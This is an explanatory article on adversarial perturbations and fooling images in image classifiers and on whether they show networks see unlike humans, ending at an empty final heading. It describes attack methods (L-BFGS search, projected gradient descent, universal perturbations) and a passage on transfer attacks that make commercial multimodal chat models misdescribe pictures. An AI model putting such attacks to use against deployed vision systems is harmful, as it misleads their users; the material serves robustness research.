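# Whether adversarial and fooling images show that convolutional networks see unlike humans

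## How convolutional networks classify images, and the argument that they see unlike humans

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "container ship" or "golden retriever". It learns by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its labels agree with the ones people gave to a large set of photographs, rather than by following rules programmers wrote for telling ships from dogs. Since 2012 such networks have classified photographs far better than earlier programs, and some neuroscientists have proposed them as models of how humans and monkeys recognise objects.

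Two discoveries seem to count against that proposal. In 2013 researchers found that a change too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel an image. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. In 2014 other researchers produced fooling images, which are patterns in which people recognise no object but which a network assigns to a class with near certainty. Many concluded that convolutional networks do not see as people do. Whether that follows depends on how the networks work and on what "see" means.

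### From pixels to a label

The input to a network is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. Image files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) represents a classifier as a function f that takes a list x of m pixel values to one of k labels.

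The function consists of many copies of a simple part called a unit. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (Kriegeskorte, 2015, *Deep Neural Networks*). This function often leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

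In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its inputs from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same set of weights, called a filter. For example, a three-by-three filter might have weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right. On a patch of uniform grey, the products of the weights and pixel values sum to 0. On a patch with values of 0.1 in the left and middle columns and 0.9 in the right, each row contributes 0.8 and the sum is 2.4. So the filter responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right. Convolution slides the filter across the whole image, producing a map of where such edges are. A layer has many filters, and training sets their weights.

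Next, max-pooling divides each map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. If an edge moves by a pixel but stays within its block, the output hardly changes, so pooling gives some tolerance to small shifts. Later layers apply new filters to the pooled maps, so their units draw on larger and larger parts of the image and respond to more complex patterns, from curves to parts of objects to whole faces or cars.

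The last layers are "fully connected", meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The final layer has one unit per label, and each unit produces a score z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of label i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j. With three labels and scores of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The network's confidence in a label is that label's probability. Because the probabilities always add up to 1 over the available labels, a picture of something else still receives one of those labels.

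### Training on labelled photographs

A network starts with random weights, so its first answers are useless. The loss measures how bad an answer is, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is about 0.07 if the highest-scoring label is correct and about 4.1 if the lowest-scoring one is. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the layers to compute how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. The training program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times over the whole collection of images. A standard network is one trained in this way only to label ordinary images correctly.

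Researchers in this field often use three collections of images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, in greyscale, 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. ImageNet has more than 14 million images. The part most studies use comes from an annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has over a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one correct label from 1000 categories. People supplied the labels, many of them as paid online workers, so a network's accuracy on ImageNet measures how often it agrees with people about ordinary photographs.

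Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) introduced AlexNet, the network that made the method famous, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with 60 million adjustable numbers. Training took six days on one workstation with two graphics processors and went through the image set 90 times. They enlarged that set with shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs.

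### Gradients and the size of a change

Much of the research on adversarial images depends on a second use of backpropagation, in which the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. The backward pass then computes how much the probability of a label would change if each pixel value changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which has one number for every pixel value. If an image had only three pixel values and the gradient for "ship" were (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), raising the first and third values by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 would raise the probability of "ship" by about 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.005, or 0.008. The estimate holds only for small changes, because changing the image also changes the gradient.

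Kriegeskorte points out that the procedure normally used to reduce a network's errors by slightly adjusting its weights can also find small changes to an image that cause an error. This requires full knowledge of the network's connections. Nobody knows a human brain's connections that fully, so nobody can compute the corresponding gradient for a person.

"Small" needs a definition too. Researchers write the change as a list r, with one entry per pixel value, and measure it with a norm, a formula that gives a list of numbers a single size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is simply the largest entry, ignoring signs. The two can rank changes differently, as a four-value image is enough to demonstrate:

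| Change r | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The change that touches every value is the larger of the two by L2 and the smaller by L∞. On a real photograph the gap is much wider. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 in the L∞ norm, so no colour value may move by more than 4 of its 255 steps. The largest change an experiment allows is called its perturbation budget, written ε. If all 150,528 values move by the full 4 steps, the L∞ norm is about 0.016 and the L2 norm about 6.1. Both norms are used as stand-ins for visibility because they are easy to compute, but neither directly measures what a person would notice.

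### Why anyone took the networks for models of human vision

The standard measure in the 2012 ImageNet competition was top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's was 16.4%, and the next team's was 26.2%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), later winners lowered the error to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017.

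The human error rate usually used for comparison is 5.1%, from an annotator who practised on the categories and then labelled 1500 test images, with example photographs of every class for reference. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result below that rate, but cautioned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Many of the human errors came from fine distinctions between similar classes, or from not knowing that a class existed.

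The case for a likeness between convolutional networks and human vision draws on the networks' biological roots as well as their high accuracy, which alone would be weak evidence. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces their design to Hubel and Wiesel, who found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar at a particular orientation and position, much as a filter does. Complex cells tolerate some movement of the bar, much as pooling does. In 1980, Fukushima built a layered model based on these two kinds of cell, and today's convolutional networks descend from it.

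Lindsay does not count these parallels as support, because engineers put them there. A match that nobody built in should count as support, and neuroscientists reported several from 2014 on. When a network and a macaque monkey viewed the same pictures, the activity of the network's units predicted the activity of the monkey's neurons better than any earlier method had, though no one had trained the network on brain recordings. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons more accurately. Late layers matched the inferior temporal cortex, which supports object recognition, and somewhat earlier layers matched an area that precedes it. In 2018 Kubilius and colleagues wrote that deep convolutional networks had become established as "the best class of candidate models" of this part of primate vision.

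### The argument in three premises

Against this background, adversarial and fooling images looked like an embarrassment. The argument from them can be set out as follows:

1. On certain images, a convolutional network changes its answer although the image has barely changed, or answers confidently although the image contains nothing recognisable.
2. People do neither on those images.
3. Such a difference in answers reveals a difference in how networks and people see.

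It follows that convolutional networks see unlike humans.

The behaviour in the first premise surprised researchers because it violated two expectations. Szegedy and colleagues describe the first, that a network which labels an image correctly should give the same label to every image within some small distance of it, because tiny changes do not normally turn one kind of object into another. A network that has learned what a bus looks like should not switch to "ostrich" when the pixels change by amounts nobody can see. The second expectation, about fooling images, is looser. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, reasoned that if a network is almost certain that an image is a handwritten digit, one might expect the image to resemble a digit.

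The premise about people has two readings that are easily confused. The first is that images computed to mislead a network do not mislead people, which anyone can test by showing people the images. The second is that human vision has no such weakness, so no tiny change to an image could make a person mistake a bus for an ostrich. In 2015 Kriegeskorte considered it unknown whether the second is true, because the method for finding such changes needs access to every connection in the system under attack. He thought it possible that each brain has its own adversarial examples, which would not work on anyone else.

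Most of the later dispute is about whether different answers imply different ways of seeing. Lindsay makes a general point about errors that supports this inference. There is one way to be right about a photograph and many ways to be wrong, so mistakes can tell us more than successes about how a system works. Two students with perfect marks may have used different methods, which only a wrong answer would reveal. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) draw the inference explicitly in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. To them, confident labels for such images suggest that people and current networks classify images in "fundamentally different ways". *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) still counts the response to adversarial examples among the important differences between networks and people.

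### Four things "seeing unlike humans" could mean

The conclusion of the argument is vague, and at least four separate claims can hide in it.

The most modest claim is that networks and people label the same images differently. This concerns only their behaviour. Reznik and colleagues describe it in terms of categorisation boundaries, the dividing lines in the space of all possible images where one label changes to another. Networks and people can agree on ordinary photographs even if their boundaries lie far apart elsewhere, because ordinary photographs fill only a tiny part of that space.

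A stronger claim is that networks and people use *different features*. A feature is any property of an image that is relevant to its label. A person might recognise a cat by its outline and a network by the texture of its fur. They would still agree on nearly every photograph of a cat, since cats normally have both features. Lindsay reports several studies in which networks relied too much on texture and too little on shape, although some researchers defend networks as models of human sensitivity to shape. To separate the two features, an experimenter has to make images in which they conflict.

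Another way to compare people and networks is by which images each treats as the same. Every visual system discards information, so some images that differ in their pixels will have the same effect on it. A person groups a photograph with an adversarial example made from it, but the network does not. The network may also group a fooling image, such as a patch of static, with photographs of lions, which no person would do. These groupings can differ even when both rely on the same kind of feature. For example, two observers might both go by outline, but one might tolerate much more distortion than the other.

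Finally, the claim may be about *different internal processing*, meaning the steps between image and answer, regardless of the answer. Lindsay cites a distinction between functional models, which have to match only the outputs of the system they represent, and mechanistic models, which must also have parts that correspond to the system's physical parts. Neuroscientists who pair network layers with brain areas intend their models to be mechanistic. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) interprets adversarial examples in this sense, as a misalignment between network and brain representations under certain small changes to the input.

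Convolutional networks certainly process images differently from the brain in some ways. In a standard network, signals run in one direction, from image to label, whereas the visual cortex has many feedback and sideways connections. Lindsay notes that such networks are thought to correspond only to the earliest stages of visual processing, and advises experimenters who compare them with people or animals to show the pictures very briefly. Kriegeskorte adds that differing from the brain is not in itself an objection to a model, because every model leaves things out. A critic has to show that a model without the difference predicts neural activity or behaviour better.

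Published versions of the argument do not always distinguish these claims. When Reznik and colleagues write that the behaviour of models and humans can "differ sharply", they mean their answers. Dujmović and colleagues' phrase "fundamentally different ways" must refer to features or processing. This second claim needs more evidence, because either a deep or a shallow difference in method could produce different answers.

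## Adversarial perturbations and how they are computed

An adversarial perturbation has to change the network's label for an image without changing the correct label. A few added strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a network that then labels it "8" is correct. A large enough perturbation can remove the object entirely. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget, the most that each pixel may change, is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this point about an earlier defence. Other researchers had reported that it kept 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, so the attack in that test must have been weak. In practice, researchers keep the budget small and assume that the correct label stays the same,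 usually without checking with human viewers.

Random noise can be as small as an adversarial perturbation, but it moves each pixel up or down by chance instead of moving the pixels together in a direction chosen to change the network's answer.

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for such a change as an optimisation problem. They picked an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the change r that would

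minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward for a computer to handle, because the network's answer either is l or is not, and so gives the search no slope to follow. They replaced it with the loss for label l, which falls gradually as the network's confidence in l rises:

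minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with x + r still between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalizes changes to the image. When c is very high, the search leaves the image, and therefore its label, unchanged. When c is very low, the search produces l but changes the image more than necessary. So they repeated the search with different values of c, looking for a small change that still produced l. Each search used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that follows the gradient and uses earlier gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. This procedure would find the smallest possible change if the loss had a simple bowl shape. A network's loss doesn't have that shape, so a smaller perturbation may exist.

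The search succeeded on every image they tried. To compare images of different sizes, they measured distortion as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values. For AlexNet, they altered randomly chosen photographs until the network classified them as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values in an ordinary image file.

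On MNIST, a small network with two hidden layers misclassified every digit altered to fool it, at an average distortion of about 0.06. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger. This made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Random noise of size 0.1, also larger than the adversarial distortion, caused no errors on the training digits in either of the two-layer networks they tested. The effect of an adversarial perturbation therefore depends almost entirely on its direction rather than its size.

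"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively explains how a network can do well on new images even though nearly all of them have adversarial examples close by. Adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which a random draw from the number line will practically never hit, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point. Szegedy and his coauthors added that they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

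### Other networks and other images

If a perturbation exploited only chance features of one network's training, it should not mislead another network. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. Then they altered test digits to mislead each network and tested the other two on them. The table gives the share of digits each network got wrong.

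| Source of the change | Distortion | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on A | 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed on B | 0.06 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed on C | 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed on A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed on B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Computed on C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
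| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smaller size, perturbations mostly transfer weakly between networks. This is unsurprising, since the search stops as soon as an image crosses the first network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further on. Enlarging the same perturbations to 0.1 made transfer stronger. Those computed on A then misled C on 43% of digits, though the two networks shared no training images. Random initial weights and the particular choice of training images cannot explain this. A later explanation is that the networks learn the same features from similar data.

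Some other error rates in the paper probably don't show transfer, although they appear to. For instance, a heavily constrained linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered to fool a two-layer network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

A single perturbation can also change a network's label for most photographs, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern v and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that would, adds this to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats the whole pass until v changes the labels of enough images in the set.

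Patterns computed from 10,000 training photographs, and limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10 of the 255 steps, changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on which of six convolutional networks was tested. For one network, a pattern computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed the label of over 30% of new images. The patterns also transferred between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels in each of the other five. The networks assigned many of the altered images to a few "dominant" classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected of occupying large regions of the space of images.

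### Projected gradient descent

The 2013 method looks for the smallest change that produces a given label. Most later work fixes the budget first and then looks for the change within it that does the most damage. The standard algorithm for this is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues studied in detail. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
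2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 107, then to 109, and the algorithm resets it to 108. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step from the original image, as large as the budget allows. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

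This procedure is not guaranteed to find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Even so, a network's accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because someone may find a stronger attack that lowers it. Evaluators now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and count an image as correctly labelled only if all four fail. The share of test images counted as correct is the network's robust accuracy.

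### Adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training images, and found a slight improvement on ordinary digits. Mądry and colleagues made this the whole of training. In ordinary training the program looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. In adversarial training it looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

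minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of loss(θ, x + r, y) over all r within the budget ],

where y is the correct label of x. At each step, the program takes a batch of training images and runs projected gradient descent on each one against the network as it currently stands. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels. Since the adjustment changes the network, the old perturbations may no longer work, so the next step computes new ones.

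A theorem by Danskin implies that this lowers the worst-case loss for sufficiently smooth functions, even though the worst case changes whenever the weights do. Networks with max-pooling are not quite smooth enough for the theorem to apply, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the resulting network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. CIFAR-10 was harder, and with a budget of 8/255 the network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% on ordinary images after standard training, so training for robustness reduced accuracy on them. It also needs large networks, since small ones trained this way assigned the same label to every image. Training on examples from the one-step method failed at larger budgets because the network learned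 to handle that narrow set of examples but had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

Transfer attacks did far less harm to the robust CIFAR-10 network. It labelled 86.0% of images correctly when the perturbations came from a standard copy, and 64.2% when they came from another robust copy.

### The best robust networks in 2026

Researchers usually track progress on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of its entries. The best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a convolutional network with 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.3% under attack, up from 45.8% in 2017. The best on ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, is a version of Swin-L modified after training, with 78.8% accuracy on ordinary images and 62.1% under attack. Another robust Swin-L scored 79.7% and 62.3% on the 1000-image sample that Reznik and colleagues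 used.

The leaderboard may understate what is possible, because its newest entry dates from 2024. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024) reported 83.9% and 71.0% on ImageNet under the same attack and budget. Their network had a billion adjustable numbers and was trained on more than a billion images from the web. Adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, so they did most of it on shrunken images with weak attacks, saving full-size images and stronger attacks for the end.

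Even this network loses 13 percentage points under attack. Robust networks are also still less accurate on ordinary photographs. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with standard networks of the same design and found an average gap of 8.5 points. Adversarial training has greatly reduced the weakness but is far from removing it.

### Networks without convolution

The first evidence on whether convolution causes adversarial examples dates from their discovery. The MNIST networks in the transfer experiments were linear classifiers and small fully connected networks with no convolutional layers, and all had adversarial examples.

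Modern image recognition offers a better comparison. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list by mixing in information from the other patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. It has no stack of sliding filters. Swin-L is a transformer that mostly mixes patches within local windows, while ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network of about the same size. The four robust ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues studied include two of each kind:

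| Network | Type | Adjustable numbers | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Size seems to matter more here than type, although ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule than the others. Wang and colleagues compared the two types more fairly by training them with the same recipe. On ImageNet alone, the convolutional network did slightly better under attack, with 54.2% against 52.5% for the transformer. With larger networks and 400 million added web images, the transformer did better, with 62.2% against 58.5%. If convolution were the source of the problem, one would expect the transformer to do better by more than a few points,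 regardless of the amount of data.

Transformers without adversarial training are as vulnerable as standard convolutional networks. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of vision transformer on finding other pictures of the same landmark. With changes of at most 3/255, the retrieval score of all three fell below 1.6%. Perturbations also transfer between the two types of network. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) computed perturbations on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and tested them on ConViT, a transformer whose design initially favours nearby patches, much as convolution does. An ordinary attack succeeded on 13.7% of images. Computing the gradients on copies of each image warped as if seen from other angles raised the rate to 49.3%. Low transfer rates may therefore be due more to a weak attack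 than to a real difference between the networks.

Multimodal chat models, which answer questions about pictures, are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Such a model passes an image through a vision encoder, often a transformer trained to match pictures with captions, and feeds the result to a language model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that projected gradient descent lowered the accuracy of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, though by different amounts. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, traced the problem mainly to the encoder. Replacing it with one adversarially trained on a large scale made the chat model considerably more robust. Adversarial training of a chat model that kept its ordinary encoder made it perform worse, even on unaltered images.

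The weights of commercial models are secret, so attackers have to rely on transfer from other networks. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues altered pictures so that each resembled an unrelated target picture in the internal activity of five open networks. In August 2026 they showed 1000 of these images to each of five commercial models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On average, 66.7% of the attacks succeeded, with rates from 55.7% to 81.2%. In similar tests in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

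The 66.7% success rate was measured with a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, and an attack counted as a success if another AI model rated the description of the altered picture at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to that of the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that its own attack, tested on somewhat older models, succeeded only about 3% to 15% of the time at a threshold of 0.9. So the attacks often make a chat model name the wrong subject, but rarely make it describe the target picture in detail. They also provide little evidence about architecture, because the companies do not publish the designs of their encoders.

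The case against blaming convolution therefore rests on the open networks. The fully connected networks of 2013 are stronger evidence than vision transformers, which still apply the same weights to every patch, as a convolutional layer does. Changing the training while keeping the architecture makes a large difference. After standard training, the convolutional network that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST got only 6.4% of digits right under the weak one-step attack. After adversarial training, the same design got 89.3% right under a much stronger attack. If adversarial perturbations reveal a way of seeing unlike ours, very different networks acquire it from ordinary training on images, and convolution is neither necessary nor sufficient to produce it.

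## Why many tiny changes can add up

Networks of very different designs have adversarial examples, so researchers have looked for a cause that the designs share. One possible cause is geometric. An image has so many pixel values that changes too small to see in any one of them may add up to a large effect on the network's output.

### The linear account

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear classifier, whose score for a label is a weighted sum of its n inputs: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Nothing cancels, and the score rises by

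ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n,

where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel ever moves by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of pixels.

If a two-label classifier has 150,528 inputs and weights of size 0.01, the sizes of the weights sum to about 1,505. With an ε of 1/255, one step on the scale of an ordinary image file, the aligned change moves the score by about 5.9, enough to take the probability of one label from 5% to 95%. A random change of the same size raises the score at about half the inputs and lowers it at the rest, so the effects mostly cancel. The typical total is 0.01 × √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 0.015, which would take a probability of 50% to 50.4%.

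Real networks behave similarly. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) tested four networks on 200 ImageNet photographs. The networks labelled 81.8% of them correctly on average. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.02 at every pixel value did not change their accuracy. When the choice to add or subtract at each value was instead based on attacks on 270 other networks, accuracy fell to 13.2%, even though every value still changed by 0.02.

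A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close to linear over short distances. Designers choose units that respond in proportion to their input because such units are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method exploits this by using the gradient of the loss where the linear case uses the weights:

r = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

The fast gradient sign method needs only one backward pass. With an ε of 0.007, it changed how GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, labeled a photograph of a panda. The table shows how it affected several smaller classifiers. Maxout units output the largest of several weighted sums, while the units of an RBF network respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

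| Classifier | Images | ε | Errors | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% (on errors) |

A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. The RBF network, the least linear of the four, also made many errors, but with hardly any confidence.

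Tiny changes can fool shallow classifiers too. One of the plain linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013 got every digit wrong at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same distortion that fooled their networks with two hidden layers.

The linear account also casts doubt on the 2013 suggestion that adversarial examples are scattered through image space like the rational numbers. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further in the direction their method gave, the scores changed almost linearly and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. If the errors fill broad regions, a perturbation only has to point in roughly the right direction to mislead a second network, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong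 label 84.6% of the time.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of an ordinary image also grows with the number of pixels. If the score and the effect of the perturbation grow at the same rate, extra pixels do not make the classifier easier to mislead. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier on each size to tell 3s from 7s. Misleading either classifier on 99% of digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel, although one had 51 times as many inputs.

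One artificial task had no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right equally. Changing its answer required shifting the right half past mid-grey, which would change a person's answer too.

The smallest change per pixel that brings an image to a linear classifier's boundary is the image's score, measured from the boundary, divided by the summed sizes of the weights. In the example with 150,528 inputs, those sizes sum to 1,505, so an image with a score of 5 needs a change of 0.003, which is less than one step. In the black-and-white task, 5,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 would give a white image a score of 25, and the weights would sum to 50, so the change needed is 0.5. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general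 condition, which is that the score must be small compared with the weights. High dimension is therefore not enough unless the classifier also relies on weights whose contributions largely cancel out on ordinary images.

Tanay and Griffin proposed how this could happen. Ordinary images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In a simple example, images have only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, with one class at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). A classifier that uses only x₁ has its boundary at distance 1 from both. A classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂ also labels both correctly, but its boundary passes within 0.01 of each. Since x₂ is always zero in the training images, their labels give no reason to prefer the first classifier. Even if x₂ varies slightly, the boundary can tilt a long way while changing few labels. If the variance of x₂ is a millionth that of x₁, tilting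 the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the classifier's boundary tilted because of overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training images. With a strong penalty on large weights, the classifier of 3s and 7s did little more than compare each digit with the average 3 and the average 7, and only a visible change to the image would mislead it. When the penalty was weak, the boundary tilted almost 90 degrees from the one that comparison gives, and small changes that looked like noise could mislead the classifier. Tanay and Griffin suspected that the boundaries of deep networks tilt for the same reason.

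Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole cause of adversarial examples, because they appear even when a network never sees the same training example twice, and the perturbations transfer even between networks trained on different images.

### Errors in high-dimensional spaces

The evidence for this comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). They trained networks to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. One network, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

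The explanation lies in an odd property of high-dimensional spheres. On a globe, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface stays far from the equator. In 500 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1% of it has to reach almost that far, and most points on the sphere are then close to the cap. Any other arrangement of the same number of errors would bring them closer still. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

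Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An error rate of 1% gives 2.33 standard deviations, and so a distance of 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000.

This limit holds for any classifier that makes errors, whatever its design. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived similar limits for images produced by a smooth generative model, a program that turns random numbers into pictures.

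Photographs and digits do not spread evenly over a sphere, however. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow errors to be about five times further away. Adversarial training also reveals a difference from the spheres, where errors can be moved further away only by making fewer of them. Image networks trained this way withstand larger perturbations while making more errors on ordinary pictures.

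Even on the spheres, the limit applies only to classifiers that make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to build a robust classifier for that task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such results as "a warning about geometry" and not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

### Errors in random noise

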